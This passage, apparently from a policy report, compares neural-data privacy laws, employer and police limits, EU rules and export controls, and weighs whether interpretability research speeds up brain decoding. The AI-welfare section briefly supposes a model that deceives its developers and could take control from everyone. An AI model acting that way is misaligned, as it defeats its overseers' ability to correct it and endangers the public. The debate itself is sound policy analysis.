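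In *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), the law firm Cooley explains that Connecticut and Vermont protect only measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while Colorado, California and Montana also protect measurements of the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body). Some wristbands detect finger movements from electrical signals in the forearm, and those signals probably count as neural data in California but not in Vermont.

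Colorado treats neural data as sensitive only when a company uses or intends to use them to identify someone. A company that decodes its customers' moods but never tries to identify anyone from a recording could fall outside the rule. Montana's law excludes the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. A company that uses fMRI might argue that blood oxygen is one of these effects, since the scanner doesn't measure neurons directly. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would exclude the best-known kind of brain imaging from a law about neurotechnology.

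California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). California also lets companies collect neural data without asking first, though people can then tell them to limit certain uses. The other five states generally require consent in advance.

Vermont requires consent, and it also requires that the company's use of the data be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it collected them for. Cooley concludes that a company offering a meditation headband couldn't reuse the recordings for advertising, or to train another company's AI model, just because the customer had agreed to the recording. Cooley sees a credible argument that the company could train its own model to improve the headband, but this is less clear. A company might also try to avoid the limit by listing AI training among its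 purposes from the start, and nobody knows yet whether courts would accept that.

This kind of rule could help with a problem Tang and Huth raised, which is that people who watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise their scans can help decode language. A company covered by Vermont's law would have trouble adapting a decoder with such scans if it had collected them for another purpose.

Delaware has the strictest limits on selling neural data. Under its new law, a company can sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product the customer asked for, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. The company must also give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of that consent for five years.

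These laws cover mass-market companies better than they cover targeted surveillance. Vermont's law applies to companies that handle sensitive data from at least 3,000 residents, or ordinary personal data from at least 35,000. A firm that decoded the thoughts of 200 chosen people could stay below both thresholds. Delaware's main threshold is 10,000 people, but Connecticut has no minimum for companies that handle sensitive data.

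Enforcement mostly depends on state attorneys general. Until the end of June 2029, Vermont's attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. Residents can't sue under the state's law. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists a few 2026 bills that would have let individuals sue, including two in Illinois. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it has to prove each case separately and can't regulate medical devices, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

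### Employers and police

Most state privacy laws protect people as consumers, which leaves out workers. Vermont's *House Proposal of Amendment*, a version of the bill that became the state's law, excludes anyone acting as an employee from its definition of a consumer. It also exempts government bodies in the ordinary course of their operation, so it would not stop the police from using a brain scan.

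California has gone further for workers. *AB 1883* (2026) bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or to infer emotions. The ban has no exception for employees who consent, so employers can't get round it by pressing them to agree. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

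The caps from Ningbo would break both parts of this law. It is less clear whether the law bans caps that detect drowsiness, because it permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could interpret this as an exception for any safety device. A labour lawyer could reply that it permits only safety devices that don't collect neural data, which would exclude EEG caps. A court might have to decide whether employers can make train drivers and miners wear them.

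Employers can also use surveillance tools on aircraft or defence projects where a federal law or contract makes them reasonably necessary. The definition of an employee doesn't mention job applicants, so the law may not stop a company from testing people before it hires them. A police department counts as an employer and can't put such caps on its officers, but this law doesn't stop it from testing suspects.

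The penalty is at most $500 per violation. If each employee counted as one violation, testing all 10,000 employees in the earlier example would cost the company up to $5 million, and testing ten suspected thieves would cost up to $5,000. Officials who sue can also ask for punitive damages.

Under Delaware's law, a company that gives a third party a report about someone for use in an employment decision must have a contract requiring the third party to tell that person about any adverse decision based on the report. The person can then ask for a human review where one is feasible. This would apply to a company that uses EEG caps to score workers' loyalty and sells the scores to employers. An employer that analysed its own recordings wouldn't be giving a report to anyone, so the rule might not apply.

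### How European law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention neural data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person, including an EEG recording linked to a customer's account. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the recording. Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include data about health, political opinions and religious beliefs, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company usually needs explicit consent to process these.

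The GDPR's list of special categories of data does not include thoughts or emotions. A brain recording that reveals epilepsy is health data, which is on the list, but one that shows boredom during an advertisement may be ordinary personal data. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2022 by ruling that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A brain response that showed someone's political opinion would therefore probably qualify, although one that showed dislike of a manager would not.

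Under the GDPR, regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue. Regulators doubt that employees can give valid consent to their employers, because employers have power over them. The GDPR doesn't apply to police investigations, which have their own directive, or to national security.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than data. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of biometric data includes physiological signals, even those that don't identify anyone, so the ban covers EEG caps as well as cameras. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so employers can still use caps that detect drowsiness, subject to the GDPR. The Act doesn't apply to military or national-security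 uses. It classes AI lie detectors for the police as high-risk, so developers can sell them if they meet safety and documentation requirements.

### Definitions that include eye movements

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding, in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the Recommendation addresses governments, research organisations and companies. It advises against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity and calls for explicit consent. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data and other data from which someone could infer a mental state.

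The *MIND Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, takes a similar approach. It defines neural data as information obtained by using neurotechnology to measure the central or peripheral nervous system. A separate category, "other related data", covers signals such as eye movements, voice and heart rhythm when someone can use them to infer mental states. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*.

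If Congress passed the bill, companies would have no new duties at first. The FTC would get $10 million and a year to study both kinds of data and propose rules, including bans on some uses even when people consent. The White House would then write binding guidance for federal agencies. After another year, agencies could no longer buy or operate technology that processed neural data in ways that broke the guidance. If everyone met every deadline, this restriction would take effect about two years and eight months after the bill became law.

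The bill contains no general exception for intelligence agencies or federal police, but the officials who write the guidance decide which uses to permit, so they could create exceptions in it. The final limit also mentions only neural data, although the study and the guidance must cover other data, such as eye movements.

### Four cases compared

The table shows whether each law gives special protection, beyond the ordinary rules for personal data, in four situations. The research data are brain scans that a university publishes without names. A "listed trait" is something the law already treats as sensitive, such as a health condition.

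| Law | Consumer EEG headset | Published research data | Mental state inferred from neural data | Same inference from eye movements or typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Colorado | If used to identify people | Usually no | If it reveals a listed trait | If it reveals a listed trait |
| California (privacy law), Montana | Yes | Usually no | Probably | Not as neural data |
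| Connecticut, Vermont | Yes | Usually no | Unclear | If it reveals a listed trait |
| Delaware | Yes | Usually no | Probably | If it reveals a listed trait |
| California's AB 1883 | At work | No | At work | Emotions at work |
| GDPR | If it reveals a listed trait | If someone could identify the people | If it reveals a listed trait | If it reveals a listed trait |
| EU AI Act | If AI infers emotions | No | Emotions at work or school | Emotions at work or school |
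| UNESCO (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most American laws on neural data do not cover published research data. The Vermont House's proposed text, for example, exempts research that follows federal rules on human subjects. It also excludes de-identified data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person or use to infer something about them. Data may become harder to de-identify. Networks trained on EEG can already produce outputs that reveal whose recording they received, so someone with a second, named recording of a participant could search a public archive for a match. A dataset that was anonymous on release might become identifiable years later, after thousands of people had downloaded it.

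Some neuroscientists worry that strict rules could make it too hard to share data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for laws that restrict particular uses of the data but not basic research. Such a law could ban an insurer from decoding a public brain scan while still allowing a university to publish it. The law would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to find out what someone had done with a file that anyone can download.

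Whether a statute covers inferences from neural data depends on a few words in its text. Vermont protects information "generated by measuring the activity" of the central nervous system. This arguably includes a decoded sentence, since nobody could have produced it without the measurement. But the House text protects biometric and genetic data "or information derived therefrom", and doesn't repeat those words for neural data. A company could argue that legislators left them out on purpose, so that an EEG recording is sensitive but the label "anxious" inferred from it is not. California's definition excludes only what companies infer from non-neural information, which suggests that it includes what they infer from neural information.

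Delaware explicitly treats an inference as sensitive when someone uses it to reveal a sensitive category, according to the state's announcement, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). An inference of depression from a person's typing would qualify because it would reveal a health condition. An inference that an employee was planning to resign would not, because her plans are neither neural data nor any other listed category.

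A keystroke log reveals what someone typed more accurately than Brain2Qwerty can decode it from an MEG recording. Yet the recording is neural data in every state that regulates brain scans, while the log usually doesn't count as sensitive data. Legislators could defend this difference by arguing that the typist chose to press the keys, whereas a brain recording might contain things she never chose to express. That is a good reason to protect recordings of inner speech, but a weaker reason to treat a brain-based guess about someone's mood differently from an equally accurate guess based on her eyes.

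### Whether mental privacy needs new rights

Supporters of "neurorights" want human-rights law to protect the mind explicitly. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four such rights in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, whose Neurorights Foundation has campaigned for many of the new laws, argues that existing treaties were written for a world where nobody could record or alter brain activity directly.

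The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that states should not adopt the rights Yuste's group proposes. He thinks that adding rights for each new technology weakens human rights, and that supporters exaggerate how different brain data are from other information about the mind. People already have rights to privacy and freedom of thought, which courts could apply to brain decoders. Nita Farahany takes a position in between. She wants international law to recognise cognitive liberty, mainly by updating how courts interpret existing rights.

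Which right covers brain decoding could affect what the police may do. Treaties let governments limit privacy for good reasons, such as investigating a murder, so a judge who treated decoding as a privacy question might authorise a scan. Freedom of thought is absolute as long as the thoughts stay in a person's head, so if compelled decoding violates it, no warrant could make the scan lawful. Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interfering with a thought, so a suspect may have little certainty that this right would prevent a scan. A new right to mental privacy would give more certainty, but legislators could write exceptions into it.

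The Emotiv ruling partly supports both sides. The Chilean court relied on both the new protection for brain activity and the older constitutional right to privacy. It might have reached the same result without the amendment, but the amendment made it harder for judges to dismiss the case as an ordinary dispute over terms of service.

Legal rights over neural data need detailed rules to protect people. In May 2026, for example, Vermont enacted *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which recognises rights to neural privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. The act doesn't define these terms or give anyone a way to enforce the rights. It requires an advisory council to recommend definitions and protections by January 2027. According to Cooley, legislators had removed the original bill's enforceable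 privacy standards. Vermont's binding protection comes from the consumer privacy law enacted about a month later.

Critics of brain-specific rights have a stronger case on inferences. If the harm is that someone learns what a person feels, it shouldn't matter whether the evidence came from an electrode or a camera. In 2024 Farahany and Ienca, who both support stronger protection for the mind, joined Patrick Magee in proposing a category called "cognitive biometric data", which SmarterArticles' *Neurotechnology Ethics Framework* describes as broader than neural data. This category solves the problem with eye movements, but almost any behaviour, including someone's choice of music, reveals something about their mental state. A rule that required consent for all such data would therefore apply to most of the internet.

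### Whether the laws reach the decoder

In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, says the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect neural data but do not regulate any AI that uses it. The same is largely true of the laws in Connecticut, Delaware and Vermont. These laws can still limit what developers train a decoder on and whose recordings they feed into it.

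Withdrawing consent may not undo what a model has already learned from a person's brain data. Suppose someone contributes brain scans to train Brain-IT and later asks the company running it to delete them. The company could delete the scans and her voxel vectors, which are arguably personal data because they describe one brain. But the shared network would still reflect what it learned from her scans and could help decode other people's brain activity, even though it would contain nothing obviously about her.

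Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC could try the same with a brain decoder, but only if the developers had broken a rule when they collected the data. A decoder trained on paid volunteers who signed clear consent forms would be lawful, and its owner could then adapt it to a stranger using an hour of that person's scans. In most states only the stranger's recordings would raise a legal problem, and only if the law applied to whoever made them.

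California's AB 1883 and the EU's AI Act come closer to regulating decoders because they restrict what people do with an AI system. The AI Act applies to developers who sell a system for a banned purpose, even if they never collect neural data. But it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. None of these laws restricts interpretability research on language models, which usually involves no neural data and no attempt to infer anyone's emotions.

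The MIND Act could eventually change this. Its definition of neurotechnology includes systems that analyse the nervous system, which would cover decoding software as well as scanners and headsets. The FTC would have to recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and consider requiring separate consent before anyone used a person's data to build one. Under such a requirement, a volunteer could agree to a brain scan for a sleep study but refuse to let researchers use the scan to train a decoder for other people.

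## Proposals to slow or control research on brain decoding

Most neural-data laws regulate what companies do with recordings they already have. Some critics of brain decoding think that is too late and want people to stop building the technology. In *Don't Build Mindreading* (2026), Keller asked researchers not to make the datasets or the hardware, investors not to fund them, and volunteers not to sell their recordings. The essay's target was Conduit, the thought-to-text start-up. A commenter on the essay raised the possibility that interpretability research on AI models could help the same technology.

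### Why mind reading might help dictators most

Keller argues that mind reading differs from other technologies because it most benefits those who rule without consent. Keller accepts that bad people can use any technology, and that fascists' use of trains is no argument against trains. Controlling a computer by thought is about equally useful to everyone. But detecting disloyalty is of little use to friends working on a project they enjoy, somewhat useful to a company that wants to know who is about to leave, and extremely useful to a dictator.

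Even a poor detector of disloyalty could help a dictatorship stop a rebellion. A regime can handle only so many rebels at once, so people who hate it wait until they expect others to join them. Suppose that one of a hundred officers would rebel alone, a second would join one rebel, a third would join two, and so on. Once the first officer acts, all hundred rebel, but if the regime has already removed the second officer, the rebellion stops at one. If a detector catches each doubter with a probability of only 20%, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all of the first ten. Real officers are less neatly ordered, and removing one matters less if several others would join at the same point.

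Decker argues in *No, We Should Not Develop Telepathy* that a regime would only need to scan the people who could replace its leader, because it can already suppress a crowd as long as its soldiers are willing to shoot. Scanning a few thousand officers is also far more practical with today's equipment than scanning a population. But each false alarm can lead the regime to lose a loyal officer.

Secrecy also protects people who disobey for good reasons. Keller's example is Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews by repeatedly lying to and bribing Nazi officials, which he could not have done if they could have detected his lies.

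The next step in the argument is that even if a company sells only to customers it trusts, its technology can spread to others through the employees it trains, the datasets it creates and the supply chain it builds. Keller cites policing software that IBM sold in China and that was later used in Xinjiang. IBM eventually cut ties, but it couldn't take back the technology.

Finally, Keller argues that delaying brain decoders is valuable. When they arrive depends on what people choose to work on, and postponing a harmful technology is worth more if the world is about to change quickly. This assumes that the world will be better prepared later. If AI helps dictators entrench themselves in the meantime, there could be more of them in power to use a decoder in 2035 than in 2030.

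### What the essay's critics say

Some commenters proposed using mind reading on people in power. Candidates for high office could take a test of whether they intend to keep their promises, and officials could take regular tests for corruption. Others replied that these people would refuse, citing state secrets, or would insist on a device they had tuned themselves. Existing institutions would also choose the questions, and might reward obedience. Voters can already see when politicians lie, and often don't act on it. Who would test whom probably depends on how power is distributed when the technology arrives.

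Reliable lie detection could also free innocent prisoners and solve old crimes, but Keller doesn't weigh these benefits. A reader of Decker's essay added that the US Constitution already limits forced mind reading by protecting against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. These protections may be weaker than they sound. In 1966 the Supreme Court let prosecutors use blood taken from a drunk-driving suspect without his consent, because it was physical evidence and not testimony, and a brain scan could arguably be either. Even voluntary tests create pressure, because once innocent defendants routinely take a reliable test, a jury may treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

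The medical benefits are harder to dismiss. Keller describes a grandfather who lost control of his fingers and would have benefited from a thought-reading headband. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem of copying entire brains into computers would be bad. Decoding is different, because even an imperfect decoder can help someone who is paralysed. Stopping work on headsets would harm patients less than stopping work on implants, which are far more accurate, but it would still hurt people who can't have surgery or don't want it.

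Several commenters think that someone will build the technology regardless. One concludes that developers should release it openly, so that people can prepare before a single government uses it in secret. Keller would answer that people can still choose the pace. They disagree partly about whether a dictatorship needs American research. As described below, a Chinese military academy bought brain-recording equipment from a Texas company. The purchase suggests that foreign suppliers are useful to such a government, but also that it will pursue brain research whatever Conduit does.

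Current devices may also read too narrow a signal for surveillance. One commenter expects users to learn to focus on words in a particular way, and the headband to learn only that signal. The evidence so far mostly supports this. The Stanford implant produced mostly gibberish from free thought, and Brain2Qwerty relies mainly on finger movements. Keller expects researchers to move from decoding text to measuring a person's associations with certain words, and calls this a research task with a verifiable outcome. But verifying it would be difficult, because a regime would need recordings from officers whose true loyalty it already knew, and disloyal officers hide their disloyalty.

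### Testing the link to interpretability

Even if interpretability methods transferred to brains, as the commenter fears, they would speed up surveillance only if they led to a brain decoder being built sooner than it otherwise would have been.

Suppose a useful decoder requires a wearable sensor (ready in 2034), enough recordings (ready in 2031) and a good enough method (ready in 2029). The decoder will arrive in 2034, even if interpretability brings the method forward to 2027. It would arrive sooner only if the better method could work with a worse sensor that was ready earlier, for instance in 2032. By any route, interpretability therefore speeds up decoders only if it removes the obstacle holding them back.

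The best evidence that interpretability algorithms speed up progress in brain decoding would be a decoder whose accuracy on the same recordings improved more when its developers added an interpretability method than when they put equal effort into ordinary machine learning. No published decoder seems to meet this test. Sparse autoencoders found more nameable patterns in scarce fMRI data than older methods did, but they haven't made decoding more accurate. Linear probes can't have caused a speed-up, because neuroscientists were already using similar classifiers.

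Unpaired translation is the best candidate, because it could reduce the need for a target's cooperation, and Rishi Jha worked on it for both text embeddings and brains. But James Haxby's group rotated different people's brain responses into a common space in 2011, using a film that all the participants had watched, and by 2017 language researchers had matched the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. Someone would probably have combined these ideas within a few years. The method also treats a model's output as a set of points and doesn't require understanding how the model works.

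A dictionary of language-model features would speed up decoding if it let a decoder recover more text, or adapt to a new person with less data, than the model's ordinary activations do. So far, sparse features have only matched ordinary activations at predicting brain responses to language. Developers could already use the ordinary activations, so the gain is close to zero. This could change if the features that Lepori and colleagues found useful in all eight of their participants shorten the session needed to align a decoder to a new person.

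Decoder developers could reuse interpretability libraries that record, edit or decompose activations. Inspecting their code would show whether they did, and comparing them with similar teams that didn't would show whether it saved time. RuxyTrace's adapter inserts brain data into the middle of a language model. An interpretability library makes this easy, but a competent engineer could write that part in an afternoon without one. Open language models and general machine-learning libraries contributed much more. Coding agents, which tuned the second Brain2Qwerty, are likely to make specialised libraries even easier to replace.

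Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* reports that Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on 23 July, after a year and a half working on alignment and model safety, and joined Conduit the next day. She is an example of someone moving from AI safety to brain decoding, though alignment is a broader field than interpretability. She describes Conduit's main task as collecting far more neural data than academic researchers ever have, and training models to connect it with what people are doing, such as the text they write. Thousands of engineers outside AI safety can train large models, but a start-up can still gain a lot from one good researcher. How much her move sped up Conduit's work depends on whom it would have hired instead and whether that person would have been slower.

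Wiblin says interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. A decoding advance that depended on these researchers' particular skills would be evidence of a speed-up.

**Funding.** Investors or charities might pay for brain decoding because they see it as part of AI safety. Grant documents and investors' statements could show this. Supporters of Conduit argue that telepathy would help people keep pace with superhuman AI. Keller doubts that the benefit is large, and compares it to chess, where teams of humans and computers once seemed likely to stay ahead of computers alone. The supporters' argument is for better interfaces and doesn't depend on interpretability results. Bashkansky estimates that Conduit could be worth more than $1 trillion if it became a general platform for reading from and writing to the brain, which would give investors who agree a reason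 to fund it even without a safety argument.

Interpretability has therefore probably not brought thought surveillance noticeably closer. But this evidence comes from a field that is still weak, and the commenter was worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded.

### What slowing interpretability would cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things are built. He wants interpretability to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Like Keller, he thinks the order of inventions matters, but he favours speeding up interpretability.

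Suppose closing interpretability research delayed surveillance by a month and tools for detecting deceptive AI by a year. Closing it would make sense only if the month's delay to surveillance did more good than the year's delay to those tools did harm. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely and permanent dictatorship fairly likely might accept that tradeoff. The counterfactual test suggests that closing most of today's research would delay surveillance by much less than a month, which weakens the case for closing it.

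Interpretability also has protective uses, such as checking that a speech decoder discards silent words. Stress tests like those for AI lie detectors could help a defendant show that a brain-based test detects fear or disobedience rather than lying. Patients would benefit if developers knew which signals a decoder relies on, because the developers could then predict when it will fail. An authoritarian government would also gain from more reliable decoders, but it needs reliability less than a patient who depends on a decoder to speak, because it can frighten people even with an unreliable one.

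### Whether AI minds deserve the same protection

One commenter pointed out that "don't build mindreading" sounds a lot like "don't build interpretability" if AI systems might soon have moral standing. An AI developer resembles the dictator Keller describes, because it controls its models without their consent and wants to know which of them would defect. Yet few people who care about AI welfare oppose interpretability.

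How far the objection applies to AI depends on why mind reading is wrong. If the problem is that it strengthens tyrants, the comparison is incomplete, because a dictator's officers may be the only people who can remove him, whereas a powerful model that deceives its developers could itself take control from everyone else. Another commenter thinks that reading someone's private thoughts is wrong in itself. That principle would protect any AI system that had private thoughts and an interest in keeping them private.

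Nobody knows whether current models have such interests, and refusing to look inside them would make it harder to find out. Amodei similarly argues that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to judge whether they are sentient. A model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. With people, by contrast, no brain scan is needed to establish that they have interests. Developers also change a model's weights throughout training, which is far more intrusive than recording its activations. A model with moral standing might have a claim to limits on both, such as a rule that developers look only for signs of danger or distress.

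### What researchers could withhold

The proposals for controlling brain decoding differ in who has the power to carry them out.

| Control | Who could impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Laboratories, journals, conferences | Mistakes survive longer, and the public knows less about what decoders can do |
| Restricted datasets and decoders | Archives, universities, developers | Fewer outsiders can check results |
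| Conditions on grants | Public and private funders | Delay, and some work moves to companies |
| Export controls | Governments | Limits on foreign staff and customers |
| Limits on buyers | Governments, sellers | Checks on every distributor |
| Safeguards in devices | Manufacturers, medical regulators | More errors or extra steps for users |

AI researchers debated publication review in 2023, but they were worried about faster progress in AI rather than mind reading. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers first show work with a high potential for misuse to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They found that interpretability had so far led to very few advances in AI capabilities. They also warned that a few decisions will have most of the impact, so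 five harmless publications are no evidence that a major one will be harmless.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that researchers should eventually work in private, sharing results only within a network of people who promise not to use them to build stronger AI. He thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that closing it would hinder its growth. A commenter replied that interpretability is mostly a matter of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small problems. The commenter preferred a future in which AI arrives six months sooner but everyone can inspect their models.

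Other contributors to Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion doubted that publication was the right point to intervene. Neel Nanda thought the choice of what to research matters more, since work too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper likewise suggested avoiding such work, because secret results can still leak or inspire imitators.

Reviewers of brain-decoding research could concentrate on results that remove a target's protection, such as methods for decoding someone without an alignment session or despite attempts to resist. These deserve more caution than another dictionary of language-model features. Secrecy would be especially harmful in this field because it has published many inflated scores. Jayalath and Parker Jones could expose the timing shortcut only because the developers had described their method publicly. If only governments and companies knew how well decoders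 worked, a worker would find it even harder to challenge a false claim about an EEG cap.

Restricting access to datasets would mainly slow academics and small teams, including those who find errors. RuxyTrace built its decoder on recordings that Stanford researchers had collected, and several image decoders use the Natural Scenes Dataset. An archive could require applicants to identify themselves, describe their project and promise not to identify participants or adapt a decoder to anyone without consent. The NIH already requires committee approval for access to much of the human genetic data it stores. But an archive can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and companies such as Conduit collect their own data.

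Trained decoders may be more worth protecting than the recordings they were trained on. Someone who obtains Brain-IT's shared network can adapt it to a new person without repeating the hundreds of hours of scanning used to train it. Developers could run such a network on their own servers and let approved hospitals submit recordings. But patients' brain data would then leave the hospital, which creates a privacy problem.

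Funders can set conditions before the work begins. The NIH helped pay for the Texas decoder. It could require grant holders to test whether participants can resist a decoder and to report how much data the decoder needs from a new person. It could also refuse to fund work on decoding people against their will. These rules would cost relatively little, but they wouldn't bind Meta, Conduit or a foreign military.

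### Where US export rules stand

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has considered controls on brain-computer interfaces since 2018. In 2021 it asked for comments on questions including whether the technology could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Interface Technology Still Under Consideration*). The slides for its February 2023 conference on the subject, *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference*, include a patient group's case for giving families living with ALS access to new assistive technology.

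Companies at the time worried most about how export controls would affect their foreign staff. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Export Controls on Neurotechnology* (2021). In Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023), Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, says people born outside the United States built the industry. Another implant maker said its work had relied heavily on Chinese researchers. BIS has to consider whether a control would harm American research in this way and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad.

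The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had still not imposed an export control specific to brain-computer interfaces when it announced a settlement with the Texas company Plexon in August 2026, according to Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine*. The later announcements listed in the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026) don't mention one, but the list is incomplete and also omits the Plexon case. In June 2026, BIS sent the White House an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls", which might include one. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), the rule's description is too vague to show what it covers, but human-machine interfaces are on a related government list.

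As Export Law Blog points out, BIS's 2021 notice described brain-computer interfaces as having "bidirectional information flow". An export control based on that description could miss devices for thought surveillance, which only need to read brain activity. American export rules also generally exempt published research and open-source software, including most interpretability tools and many decoders.

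The Plexon case involved a limit on sales to a particular buyer. In December 2021 BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell to them, which BIS normally refuses. BIS alleged that they were using biotechnology to create "brain-control weaponry", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries* (2021). Between February 2022 and August 2023 Plexon exported eight systems to a listed party, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026). The systems record individual neurons through electrodes in animals' brains.

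The academy had ordered the systems through Plexon's distributor in Asia, and according to Export Law Blog, there are signs that Plexon may not have known who the customer was. That was no defence, because exporters are liable even for unintentional violations. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million but suspended it on condition that Plexon complete an audit and commit no further violations for five years. The government can therefore punish a sale to a known military buyer without a general control on the technology, but in this case it did so three years after the last shipment.

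Both kinds of rule depend on which governments and organisations the US government considers dangerous. In July 2026 BIS eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates because the country is a defence partner, although police there have reportedly used EEG tests on murder suspects. Controls designed for national security may not protect suspects in allied countries.

### Money and devices

The US Treasury has gone further than BIS. In October 2026 it proposed banning Americans from most new private investments in companies that develop brain-computer interfaces and are based in or controlled from China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia are also on its list of countries of concern. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) explains that the ban would cover implants, headsets and their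 software, whatever their purpose. It would therefore block most new American investment in a Chinese company making speech implants for paralysed people, as well as in one building loyalty tests. The same proposal would ban investment in quantum sensors only if they are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

The proposal is based on the idea that money can speed up technology. An analyst at a Washington think tank says in Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up military capabilities just as surely as transferring technology can. By the counterfactual test, American investment speeds up a company's work only if the company couldn't raise the money elsewhere. Investors outside the United States could replace American ones, and Americans could still buy shares on a stock exchange or commit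 up to $2 million to a foreign fund. Licensing and supply contracts are not investments, so a Chinese company could still pay an American one for a decoder unless export rules prevented it. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) are open for comment until 7 December 2026 and would not affect American investment in Conduit.

Safeguards built into devices could apply to American companies as well as foreign ones. Medical regulators could require a speech implant to ignore inner speech unless the user unlocks it, and to process recordings on the device. The Stanford team has demonstrated versions of the lock. Selling locked devices would make misuse harder for a hospital or a relative, but a government that wanted to read its officers' thoughts would order a device without the lock.
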